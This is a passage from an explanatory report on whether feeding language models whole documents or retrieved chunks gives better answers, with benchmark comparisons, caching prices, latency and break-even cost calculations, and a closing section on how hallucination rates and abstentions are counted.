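Document order gave a clear advantage at 5,000 tokens and above. The summaries made answers worse at every budget, probably because they left out details needed to answer the questions. ReadAgent, a more elaborate method in which the model summarizes every page and then chooses pages to reread, scored 90.3% but used 86,000 tokens per question.

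The accuracy in the first row is surprisingly high. In the Google DeepMind study, GPT-4o answered 41.1% of these questions correctly from five chunks, which contained slightly more text. The Stanford team used a later version of GPT-4o, smaller chunks and a different embedding model. It also asked the model to explain briefly before picking one of the four options. We can't tell which of these changes mattered most, but together they made about as much difference as replacing five chunks with the full text did in the earlier study.

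The best token budget depended on the model. GPT-4o did best with 30,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini peaked at 10,000 and then declined. Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama 3.1. The 8-billion-parameter version peaked at 16,000 tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version peaked at 32,000 or 48,000, depending on the type of question.

The novels were too long for GPT-4o, so the Stanford team tested full-text input only on QuALITY, whose texts are short. GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the full text and 90.4% with retrieval at a budget of 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini scored 81.0% with the full text and 81.2% with retrieval. We'd expect a near tie, since 8,000 tokens is enough to return almost all of these texts. With half that budget, GPT-4o's retrieval score was 88.9%.

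### Leaving out what the model already knew

If a model learned an answer in training, it may get the question right whatever the retriever finds. Such questions lower $e_0$ and make the two methods look more alike. The effect can be large. When the Google DeepMind team dropped the instruction to answer "based only on the provided passage", Gemini's full-text average on the seven shorter sets rose from 45.5 to 50.6.

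In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 19,188 questions from 12 existing sets and discarded those that GPT-4o could answer without any documents, leaving 13,628. The filter removed about two thirds of the Natural Questions items but only 2% of the questions about research papers. It missed questions that GPT-4o answered correctly but in different words, because it required an exact match with the accepted answer.

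On the remaining questions, the full text gave 56.3% correct answers and retrieval 49.0%. The overlap is more informative than the averages:

| | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods correct | 5,389 | 39.5% |
| Only full text correct | 2,287 | 16.8% |
| Only retrieval correct | 1,294 | 9.5% |
| Neither correct | 4,658 | 34.2% |

Preloading answered more questions correctly overall, but it missed more than a thousand that retrieval got right. A router that always picked the right method for each question would have reached 65.8% accuracy.

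With retrieval, the most common failure was that the search missed the relevant text and the model declined to answer. One question was about the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country where a politician had served in government. The model identified the country as Nigeria, but the retrieved text didn't include the ratio. With the full text, the model more often misread the question. Asked where a character in a novel lost his wealth, it replied "In Gambling" when the accepted answer was Paris.

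The results also varied by source. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, full text scored 79% and retrieval 65%, though the test included irrelevant articles to lengthen the contexts, which may have put retrieval at a disadvantage. On research papers, the methods were nearly tied, at 33.1% and 32.3%. Retrieval did better on a small set of questions about dialogues, with 38 correct answers out of 158, compared with 14 for full text.

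Li and colleagues may not have used the strongest retrieval method in this comparison. They chose RAPTOR because it answered 38.5% of questions correctly in a pilot test, compared with 20 to 22% for ordinary chunk retrieval. The Stanford results favor plain chunks, and they are a fairer test of RAPTOR's summaries because both methods had the same embedding model and token budget. Plain chunks in document order, with a larger token budget, might have closed some of the seven-point gap.

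### Stronger models gain more from the full text

The LaRA benchmark shows most clearly that the more accurate approach depends on the model. Li and colleagues wrote 2,326 questions about novels, company reports and research papers, choosing texts just under 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long so that nothing had to be cut. They changed the names of characters in the novels to make memorized answers less useful. Retrieval used both embeddings and keywords to supply five 600-token chunks, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

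Across 11 models, full text scored an average of 2.4 points higher than retrieval at 32,000 tokens, but retrieval scored 3.7 points higher at 128,000. The 128,000-token result depends heavily on Mistral Nemo, which scored 15.2% with full text and 53.3% with retrieval. Without that model, retrieval's average lead drops to 0.2 points. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 7 to 10 points higher with the full 128,000 tokens, while most of the open models did better with retrieval.

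The next table compares one model from each group at 128,000 tokens.

| | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama 3.3 70B, full text | Llama 3.3 70B, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact | 87.7% | 82.2% | 74.5% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning | 79.4% | 70.3% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Comparing parts of the text | 64.7% | 40.8% | 43.1% | 26.7% |
| Recognizing a missing answer | 56.3% | 67.3% | 44.0% | 77.7% |
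| Average | 72.0% | 65.2% | 53.7% | 60.4% |

With both models, retrieval did worst on comparison questions. Some of these questions described one side of the comparison in detail and barely mentioned the other, so the retriever found text about only one side. Others were too abstract to resemble any passage. Five chunks may also have been too few. With more chunks, Qwen 2.5 72B kept improving, but the 7B version peaked and then got worse.

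The questions may also have favoured retrieval because GPT-4o wrote the fact-finding and reasoning questions from segments of about 10,000 tokens, so their answers tend to depend on one part of the document. Questions about a whole book would probably be harder to answer from a few chunks.

Chen and colleagues reran LaRA in 2026 with models from a single family, Qwen3, which shows the effect of model size more clearly. The maximum grade is 4, and the models in this table answered without extended reasoning.

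| Parameters | Full text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| 4 billion | 2.89 | 3.08 |
| 8 billion | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| 30 billion | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| 235 billion | 3.46 | 3.32 |

The approach that scores higher changes somewhere between 8 and 30 billion parameters. The two largest models were also newer versions, so size may not be the only cause. When the models reasoned before answering, the two approaches nearly tied on the 8-billion-parameter version, with 3.23 for full text and 3.22 for retrieval. On the harder questions of LongBench-v2, the largest Qwen model with reasoning scored 52% with the full text and 45% with retrieval, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 53% and 49%.

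Shim and colleagues found an even wider split on HotpotQA questions with about 128,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 85% correctly with all the text and 55% with five retrieved passages, while Mistral Nemo answered 29% correctly with all the text and 63% with the passages. Both models had the same questions and retriever, so under the error model, nearly all of this reversal would come from how well each model reads a long text.

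The LDAR paper's results on LaRA suggest that retrieving more text doesn't always match the accuracy of providing all of it. With 50 chunks, about a quarter of the text, four commercial models averaged 80.3% on fact-finding, compared with 88.0% for the full text. LDAR, a system trained to choose how much to retrieve, averaged 90.5% using half the text. On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, LDAR scored 84%, compared with 85% for the full text.

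### When the text has no answer

LaRA's last task, hallucination detection, uses questions that sound answerable but aren't. For instance, a question might be about a figure that a company report never mentions. The correct response is to say that the text doesn't provide the answer. Any other response counts as a hallucination, meaning a statement the text doesn't support.

At 128,000 tokens, every model was better at abstaining with retrieval than with the full text, by 22 points on average. Li and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant material in the full text. Abstaining is also easier when the five retrieved chunks are clearly unrelated to the question.

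Which method is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. LaRA's average gives them a weight of one quarter. If $g$ is the full text's lead on the other three tasks and $h$ is retrieval's lead on this one, full text is ahead as long as the share of unanswerable questions is below

$$u^* = \frac{g}{g+h}$$

With GPT-4o, full text leads by 12.8 points on answerable questions and retrieval leads by 11.0 on unanswerable ones, so full text does better overall unless more than about 54% of questions are unanswerable. With Llama 3.3 70B, full text's lead is 2.3 points and retrieval's is 33.7, so retrieval does better overall once about 6% of questions are unanswerable. Questions that the handbook doesn't cover could easily make up 6% of what employees ask.

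### Whole novels and million-token windows

The largest gap in favour of preloading comes from a test that also allowed several retrieval attempts. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *SagaScale* from 1,124 questions about 103 novels in English and Chinese. The English novels average over 250,000 tokens. A model wrote the questions using both the books and encyclopedia summaries of them, so it could ask about connections across a book instead of a single passage. The team then dropped every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. In the final test, no model scored above 11.7% without the book.

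The study compared three methods. A single search returned three 512-token chunks. Agentic search let the model write up to eight queries and returned three chunks for each. The third method gave the model the entire novel.

| | Single search | Agentic search | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
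| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

All four models have million-token context windows. With the full novel, the first three did much better, and all three beat the highest agentic score of any model tested, 64.8% for Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from the full text, which fits the pattern in LaRA.

With a single search, all the models tested scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, so a stronger model hardly helped when the chunks were wrong. But at least one model using agentic search solved 72.6% of the questions that no model had solved after a single search.

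Du and colleagues also worked out why some models search better than others. Suppose that in each round the model has a chance $a$ of giving the right answer and a chance $e$ of giving a wrong one, and otherwise searches again. If the rounds are independent and there is no limit on their number, its accuracy is

$$a + (1-a-e)\,a + (1-a-e)^2 a + \dots = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

If the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly after each search ($a$) and a 10% chance of answering wrongly ($e$), it ends up right 67% of the time. If it answers more hastily and $e$ rises to 20%, that falls to 50%. The measured scores roughly fit this pattern. Models that were wrong less often when they chose to answer after one search tended to do better with agentic search.

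Models with smaller context windows gave mixed results on books that fit in them. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning scored higher with the full text (74.3%) than with agentic search (64.8%), but o1 scored lower with the full text (51.7%) than with agentic search (64.4%). Formatting may explain o1's result, because the grading software couldn't read 31% of its full-text answers, which weren't in the requested format. If those all counted as wrong, o1 got about 75% of the others right.

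In the SagaScale comparison, retrieval could return at most 24 chunks over eight searches, or about 12,300 tokens, which is less than 5% of an average English novel. In the Stanford test, GPT-4o gained three points when its budget rose from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. A similar gain on SagaScale would leave most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 19-point lead. However, SagaScale's questions may need evidence from more places, so a larger budget could help more there.

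### The comparisons side by side

The table below covers the main results. The scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row. In most rows where full text won, the model was strong for its time and retrieval supplied a few thousand tokens. None of these models came out in 2026, but Banerjee and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Full text led with all five models they tested, though on only 38 questions.

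| Source | Model | Text per question | Retriever | Retrieval budget | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, 32,000-token window | 4,900 to 85,000 tokens on average, cut to fit | Embeddings | 5 chunks, about 2,000 tokens | Retrieval, 39.6 to 37.4 |
| *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3,600 to 150,000 words on average | Embeddings, similarity order | 5 chunks, 1,500 words | Full text, 49.7 to 37.3 |
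| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Novels, cut to 117,000 tokens for the full-text run | Embeddings, document order | 48,000 tokens | Retrieval, 47.3 to 34.3 |
| Li and colleagues, 12 question sets | GPT-4o | Short exam passages to novels | RAPTOR | Fixed token limit | Full text, 56.3% to 49.0% |
| Li and colleagues, LaRA | GPT-4o | Up to 128,000 tokens | Embeddings and keywords | 5 chunks, 3,000 tokens | Full text, 72.0% to 65.2% |
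| Li and colleagues, LaRA | Llama 3.3 70B | Up to 128,000 tokens | Embeddings and keywords | 5 chunks, 3,000 tokens | Retrieval, 60.4% to 53.7% |
| *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* | GPT-4o | 2,000 to 8,000 tokens | Embeddings, document order | 8,000 tokens | Full text, 91.2% to 90.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Up to 128,000 tokens | Embeddings, then reranked | 5 chunks, 3,000 tokens | Retrieval, 3.13 to 2.98 |
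| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Up to 128,000 tokens | Embeddings, then reranked | 5 chunks, 3,000 tokens | Full text, 3.37 to 3.18 |
| Shim and colleagues, HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 128,000 tokens | Embeddings, then reranked | 5 passages | Full text, 85% to 55% |
| Du and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Novels, over 250,000 tokens on average in English | Agentic search with embeddings | Up to 24 chunks, 12,300 tokens | Full text, 79.6% to 60.6% |
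| Du and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | Novels, over 250,000 tokens on average in English | Agentic search with embeddings | Up to 24 chunks, 12,300 tokens | Near tie, 50.1% for retrieval to 49.6% |

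## What each approach costs in time and money

The extra accuracy in these comparisons usually came with a much longer prompt. Processing that much text from scratch for every question is slow and expensive. Caching avoids most of the delay, and providers now charge 90 to 97.5% less for cached text. Retrieval is still usually cheaper, though by much less than it used to be.

### Where the time goes

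The time a system takes to answer has four parts:

$$T = T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{rerank}} + T_{\text{prefill}} + n\,t_{\text{token}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $t_{\text{token}}$ is the time the model needs to write each one. Preloading skips the first two parts, and retrieval shortens the last two.

Search is usually quick. *RAGCache* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2024) cites systems that search a billion embeddings in milliseconds, although a search that must find nearly every match can take as long as the model does. Reranking is slower because a model has to read every candidate. *HyperRAG* (An, Cheng et al., 2025) compared two rerankers on 20 candidates per question. The larger one, with 2 billion parameters, led to more correct answers but handled a fifth as many questions in the same time.

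Part of the work of prefill grows in proportion to the length of the input and part grows with its square, so for $N$ tokens the time is roughly

$$T_{\text{prefill}} \approx \alpha N + \beta N^2$$

Corallo and colleagues' uncached times for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 fit this pattern, since eight times as many tokens took about 15 times as long. Fitting a curve of this form to their two measurements gives about 5.3 seconds for the 60,000-token handbook and less than 0.1 seconds for five retrieved chunks. Jin and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model of similar size needed one second for about 4,000 tokens on a much weaker chip.

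A cached handbook removes most of the prefill but still slows the writing, because the chip has to read the whole cache from memory for each new token. Llama 3.1 8B stores 131,072 bytes per token, so the cache for 85,000 tokens takes up

$$131{,}072 \times 85{,}000 \approx 11.1 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or about 11 gigabytes. The model's parameters take up another 16. For each new token, the chip reads about 27 gigabytes instead of 16, and memory speed usually limits how fast a model writes, so each token could take up to 70% longer. This helps explain why Chan and colleagues' cached system was slower than keyword search with three passages.

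### Attention designs with smaller caches

A design called grouped-query attention makes the cache much smaller. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B computes 32 queries per token but only eight keys and eight values, so four queries share each key-value pair. If each query had its own pair, the cache for 85,000 tokens would take up about 45 gigabytes.

An and colleagues mention two other ways to save memory. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores a compressed list of numbers for each token, and the model can compute the keys and values from that list. Quantization stores each number less precisely. Using one byte instead of two would halve Llama's cache.

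Unlike these methods, some newer models reduce the number of tokens that the model has to compare, by letting most layers attend only to recent text. If 24 of Llama's 32 layers kept just the latest 4,000 tokens, the cache for 85,000 tokens would shrink from 11.1 gigabytes to about 3.2, and those 24 layers would do far fewer comparisons. But only the other eight layers could attend directly to a rule near the start of the handbook.

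### A test on machine manuals

In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy, cost and response time in the same experiment. They focused on safety training at small manufacturers, where software budgets are small and a wrong answer could injure someone. They used 162 questions about a manual milling machine, a computer-controlled lathe and a collaborative robot, with reference answers that experts had checked.

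Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and the cheaper GPT-5.4 nano, answered every question with three kinds of prompt. The first contained the manuals for all three machines, always in the same order. The second contained passages found by embeddings ("semantic" retrieval), and the third contained passages found by keywords. GPT-5 Pro graded all 972 answers against the reference answers.

| | Full text | Semantic retrieval | Keyword retrieval |
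|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mini | 75.9% | 67.3% | 62.3% |
| Correct, nano | 70.4% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Helpful, mini | 79.6% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Helpful, nano | 75.9% | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Average input tokens | 247,754 | 8,399 | 8,569 |
| Cost per answer, mini | $0.1864 | $0.0070 | $0.0072 |
| Cost per answer, nano | $0.0498 | $0.0019 | $0.0019 |

Averaged over the two models, full text was correct 73.1% of the time and semantic retrieval 65.4%, but full text cost 26 times as much. Only full text was correct in 52 of the 324 pairs of answers, and only semantic retrieval was correct in 27. Hamilton and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because their test treats the two models' results on each question as independent.

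The grading may also have disadvantaged retrieval. Some questions drew on government safety rules that weren't in the prompt, so the manuals alone couldn't answer them. A model that correctly said so got no credit. Hamilton and colleagues think this affected all three methods equally. But models in other tests abstained more often with retrieved passages than with the full text, so retrieval may have lost more points here.

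At these costs, each additional correct answer from full text cost about $2.07 with mini and $0.71 with nano. A firm could also spend the money on a better model. Mini with semantic retrieval was three points less accurate than nano with full text but cost a seventh as much. Hamilton and colleagues didn't test the standard GPT-5.4, which costs $2.50 per million input tokens. At that price, 8,399 retrieved tokens would cost about two cents, less than half the cost of nano with full text.

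Full text surprisingly had the lowest average response time, even though its prompts were nearly 30 times as long. It took 4.69 seconds, compared with 5.09 for keyword retrieval and 5.40 for semantic retrieval, but neither difference from full text was statistically significant. A few answers took up to a minute, which raised the averages, but full text also had the lowest median, at 2.82 seconds, compared with 3.63 for keyword retrieval and 4.00 for semantic retrieval.

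Hamilton and colleagues list caching among the possible reasons, which seems likely because OpenAI automatically caches repeated text on supported models and every full-text prompt started with the same three manuals. But the reported costs match the prices for uncached text, so if the cache was working, the study calculated costs without it even though the measured response times included its effect.

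### What providers charge for cached text

OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024) introduced a 50% discount on repeated input, and discounts have grown a lot since then. The next table shows standard prices in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google. A "write" is the first time the provider processes the text and caches it, and a "read" is each later use.

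| Model | Ordinary input | Cache read | Read as a share of ordinary price | Cache write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | 2.5% | $10 for 5 minutes, $16 for an hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | 5% | $5 for 5 minutes, $8 for an hour |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | 5% | $10 for 30 minutes, $20 for 12 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | 5% | $2.50 for 30 minutes, $5 for 12 hours |
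| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | 5% | No separate charge |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $0.15 | 5% | $3.75 from January 12, 2027 |

The companies' terms differ in ways that affect the bill:

- **Anthropic** caches a prompt of at least 512 tokens on its current models if the developer asks for it. Each use restarts the five-minute clock at no extra cost.
- **OpenAI** caches automatically from 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later models. Each use extends the cache to at least 30 minutes from then, but doesn't restart a 12-hour period.
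- **Google** offers two kinds of caching. The automatic kind needs at least 4,096 tokens on recent Gemini 3 models, and Google doesn't guarantee a saving. Google's *Context caching* also describes an explicit kind, which guarantees the discount but charges for storage. The cache lasts an hour unless the developer chooses another period. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google charges $0.50 per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026 and $1 after that, so storing the three manuals around the clock would cost about $3 a day now.

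Some models also cost more per token when the prompt is long. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. The three manuals together fall just below that limit, but adding a fourth would probably exceed it. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards the length.

Developers can lose the discount through small mistakes. Anthropic's example is a prompt that includes the current time in the part to be cached. Because that part changes each time, the developer pays for a new write with every question and never gets a cheaper read. A cache also becomes available only once the first answer has started, so if twenty employees ask at the same moment, the developer may pay for twenty writes.

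A cheap read also isn't always fast. OpenAI keeps caches on individual machines and may send requests to another machine when they exceed about 15 a minute. Its guarantee for GPT-5.6 and later covers the price of a read during the cache's lifetime, but not the speed.

### The manuals again, with caching

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* lists cached input at $0.075 per million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 nano* lists it at $0.02, each a tenth of the ordinary price. If nearly all the manual text had come from the cache, a full-text answer would have cost about $0.0192 with mini and $0.0052 with nano, which is 2.7 times the cost of semantic retrieval instead of 26 times. With mini, each additional correct answer would have cost about $0.14 instead of $2.07.

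The study's cost figures also leave out the search. OpenAI charges $2.50 per thousand calls for its hosted search tool, which adds a quarter of a cent to each question. With nano, that would more than double the cost of retrieval, to $0.0044 per question, and cached full text would cost only about 20% more than retrieval. A firm that ran its own index wouldn't pay this fee but would need someone to maintain the index.

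For a firm whose workers ask 100 questions a day, 250 days a year, mini would cost about $4,700 a year with uncached manuals, $480 with cached manuals and $175 with semantic retrieval. These figures exclude charges for search and for refilling an expired cache. The difference of about $300 a year between cached manuals and semantic retrieval is probably less than the firm would spend on maintaining a retrieval system.

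The next table applies the study's token counts to current models. It shows the input cost of a thousand questions, assuming the manuals are already cached for every full-text question. It excludes the cost of writing to the cache, searching and generating answers. The figures are approximate because models split text into tokens differently.

| Model | Full text, uncached | Full text, cached | Semantic retrieval |
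|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,982 | $50 | $67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $991 | $50 | $34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $124 | $12 | $0.84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1,982 | $99 | $67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $991 | $50 | $34 |

With Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, cached full text costs about one and a half times as much as retrieval. With Haiku 5.5 it costs nearly 15 times as much, because the manuals trigger the higher price, unlike the retrieved passages. Full text is cheaper than retrieval only with Fable 5.2, and even then, someone who cared only about cost could use retrieval with a cheaper model.

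### When preloading breaks even

The cost condition for preloading, $P/n + c < r$, can now be written in terms of these prices. Let $N$ be the length of the collection and $m$ the number of tokens that retrieval supplies. A cache read costs a share $\rho$ of the ordinary price, and a write costs $w$ times that price. If the first question writes the cache and the rest read it, preloading is cheaper after $n$ questions when

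$$wN + (n-1)\rho N < nm, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{(w-\rho)N}{m-\rho N}$$

This works only if $m/N$ is greater than $\rho$. In the manuals test, $m/N$ was 3.4%, so the condition held at Fable 5.2's read price of 2.5% but not at the 5 or 10% that applies to most models.

With Fable 5.2, writing the manuals to the cache costs $2.48 for five minutes or $3.96 for an hour, and each later question costs about 1.8 cents less than with retrieval. The five-minute cache breaks even after 138 questions and the one-hour cache after 222, if the cache doesn't expire before then.

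Whether it expires depends on how often people ask. If questions arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and the cache lasts $L$ hours after each use, the share of questions that find it expired is $e^{-\lambda L}$. In the long run, preloading breaks even when

$$e^{-\lambda L}\,(w-\rho)N = m - \rho N$$

For the manuals, that takes about 59 questions an hour with the five-minute cache but only 5.4 with the one-hour cache, so the one-hour cache's higher write price is well worth paying unless the system is very busy.

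Those rates apply only if people ask questions day and night. In an office open eight hours a day, the cache would expire overnight, and staff would have to ask about 28 questions an hour to recover the cost of rewriting it each morning. The operator could instead keep the cache active overnight by sending a trivial question just before each hour is up. That would cost about 85 cents a night, and fewer than 50 questions the next day would recover it.

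Five chunks happen to make up exactly 2.5% of the handbook's 60,000 tokens, so with Fable 5.2 a question costs 1.2 cents whether it uses the cached handbook or retrieved chunks. Preloading therefore never recovers the cost of writing the cache. With ten chunks per question, the one-hour cache would pay for itself after about 80 questions.

The next table shows how much text a retriever has to supply before preloading can be cheaper, however many questions people ask.

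| Price of a cache read | Handbook, 60,000 tokens | Three manuals, 248,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of ordinary input | 6,000 tokens, or 20 chunks | 24,800 tokens |
| 5% | 3,000 tokens, or 10 chunks | 12,400 tokens |
| 2.5% | 1,500 tokens, or 5 chunks | 6,200 tokens |

Many of the better retrieval systems supply more tokens than this. In the Stanford test, GPT-4o answered questions about novels most accurately with 30,000 retrieved tokens. If cached tokens are billed at 5% of the ordinary input price, reading a cached novel of 250,000 tokens costs as much as reading 12,500 ordinary tokens, less than half the cost of the 30,000 retrieved ones. Agentic search can also easily pass these thresholds, though much of its input is repeated text that caching would make cheaper too.

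All of this assumes that many people ask about the same text. If each question concerned a different novel, the operator would pay for a new write nearly every time, and retrieval would be far cheaper.

Operators can also reduce $N$. Hamilton and colleagues' questions were each about one machine, but the prompt always included all three manuals. They suggest identifying the machine first and loading only the relevant text. If the manuals were equally long, this would cut the input to about 83,000 tokens. At a 5% read price, a cached question would then cost less than one with 8,399 retrieved tokens. They also suggest using retrieval by default and sending the full text only for hard questions, as Self-Route does. This saves less when the text is already cached, and if hard questions are rare, the cache may expire between them.

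### Reusing caches of retrieved chunks

Retrieval systems process some text repeatedly too. If many employees ask about leave, the same few chunks will keep appearing in prompts. Jin and colleagues designed RAGCache to store the keys and values of documents that a retriever has already returned.

Whether this helps depends on how often the retriever returns the same documents. In one set of exam questions, 3% of the documents accounted for 60% of the requests. If $h$ is the share of requests whose document is in the cache, the average prefill time is

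$$T = (1-h)\,T_{\text{full}} + h\,T_{\text{hit}}$$

RAGCache keeps caches for the most popular documents on the graphics chip and others in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. Even when the software had to copy a cache from ordinary memory, prefill was up to 3.9 times faster than processing the text again. In tests with models from 2024 or earlier, the complete system produced the first token up to four times faster than a standard setup. If $h = 0.6$ and hits take a quarter of the time, the average prefill time falls by 45%.

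The order of the chunks limits how often the software can reuse a cache, because each chunk's cache depends on the chunks before it. A chunk on part-time staff has one cache when it follows the chunk on unused leave and another when it follows the chunk on parental leave. Five chunks can appear in 120 orders. RAGCache therefore stores its caches as a tree, so two prompts that start with the same two documents share the caches for those documents and branch at the third. The software could put the chunks into a standard order to get more matches, but Jin and colleagues decided against this because the order can affect the quality of the answer.

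An alternative is to process every chunk by itself in advance and join the caches when a question arrives. The positions will be wrong, since every chunk was processed as if it came first, but this is easy to fix in models that represent position by rotation. If the software computed a key for position $a$ and now needs it at position $b$, it can rotate the key by the difference:

$$R_b\,k = R_{b-a}\,(R_a\,k)$$

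The missing context is harder to fix. Suppose one chunk ends with the five-day limit on unused leave, and the next begins "This limit does not apply to part-time staff". When the model processes them together, attention adds information about the five-day limit to the keys and values for "this limit". If the model processed the second chunk alone, those keys and values lack that information. The model can still connect the two chunks while it answers, but with less information.

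Software can recompute the keys and values for some of the tokens after joining the chunks, but this gives up part of the time saved. Developers can also train the model or the caches to work in combination. Such training seems to matter a great deal, since Hardalov and colleagues' cartridges worked well together only after being trained jointly.

Reranking avoids both problems because the reranker reads each chunk separately, with the question after it, so a stored cache gives the same score as processing the chunk again. An and colleagues used stored caches to speed up the 2-billion-parameter reranker in their comparison. With 20 candidates, it handled 2.2 times as many questions as it did without them, with no loss of accuracy, but it was still less than half as fast as the smaller reranker.

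Storage is the main cost of caching chunks. With Llama 3.1 8B, a 300-token chunk takes up 39 megabytes, so the company archive of 40 million tokens would need about 5.2 terabytes. That would fit on a few ordinary solid-state drives but not in a graphics chip's memory, so the software would have to load the chunks it needed for each question.

Only operators who run their own models can join caches in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI reuse a cache only when the new prompt matches it from the beginning. Their customers could instead start every prompt with the most frequently retrieved chunks, in a fixed order, and add any others after them.

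## Does grounding reduce hallucination?

Operators pay for the extra text largely because they expect a grounded model to make fewer things up. They reason that a model without sources guesses at facts it never learned, and that a document supplies those facts. But missing knowledge is only one cause of error. The search may return the wrong passage, the document may not apply to the case, and the model may misread a good source or answer a question the text doesn't cover. If this account is right, grounding should help most where the model knows least, and most of the remaining errors should come from searching and reading.

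Test results depend heavily on what testers count as hallucination. Supplied text could reduce false statements, unsupported statements or both. Testers also have to decide how to score questions the model declines to answer.

### Ways of counting abstentions

Suppose 100 employees put questions to a chatbot, first without the handbook and then with it, and get these (invented) results:

| | Without the handbook | With the handbook |
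|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 12 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 8 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 12% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 60% | 13% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 38% | 60% |

The handbook cut the number of wrong answers by more than half, but the rate in the last row went up. The chatbot failed to answer only a few questions correctly, and on most of those it guessed instead of abstaining. Wrong answers as a share of all questions show how often employees get a false answer, and wrong answers as a share of attempts show how far employees can trust the answers they get. The last row shows how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

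Which of two models appears more accurate can depend on how the error rate is calculated. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google benchmarks, one of which has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but five open models had failed every question. GPT-5 mini abstained on 68% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%. GPT-5 mini looks slightly better when wrong answers are measured as a share of all questions (16% versus 22%), much worse as a share of attempted questions (50% versus 22%), and far better as a share of questions not answered correctly (20% versus 94%).

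Different ways of counting probably also explain why two companies reported very different hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave a rate of 4.2% for Astra and, within three hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that gets 96 questions out of 100 right, gets two wrong and abstains on two has a rate of 50% by that method and 2% as a share of all questions. The two companies probably also used questions of very different difficulty.

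### What models do without sources

Artificial Analysis tests recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

It also gives a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, less than a quarter as many wrong answers as Fable gave.

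Developers can train a model to guess less without giving it any documents. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon guessed on just 4% of the questions it didn't get right. But Carbon gave no answer, or only a partial one, to more than a third of the questions. More training in caution wouldn't let it answer those questions, which require a source.

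### The first measurements, in dialogue

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues found that people judged quiz clues more factual when the system writing them used retrieval. Shuster, Poff and colleagues measured false statements directly in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). The Facebook team trained chatbots on conversations in which one person could consult Wikipedia, then tested them on topics those conversations hadn't covered.

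Researchers from the lab rated 100 replies per system. They marked a reply as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or mixed up facts. They could see the retrieved passage that overlapped most with each reply, but only to trace where the reply's content came from, so the ratings measure factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to the passage. Every system in the table used the same small language model, BART.

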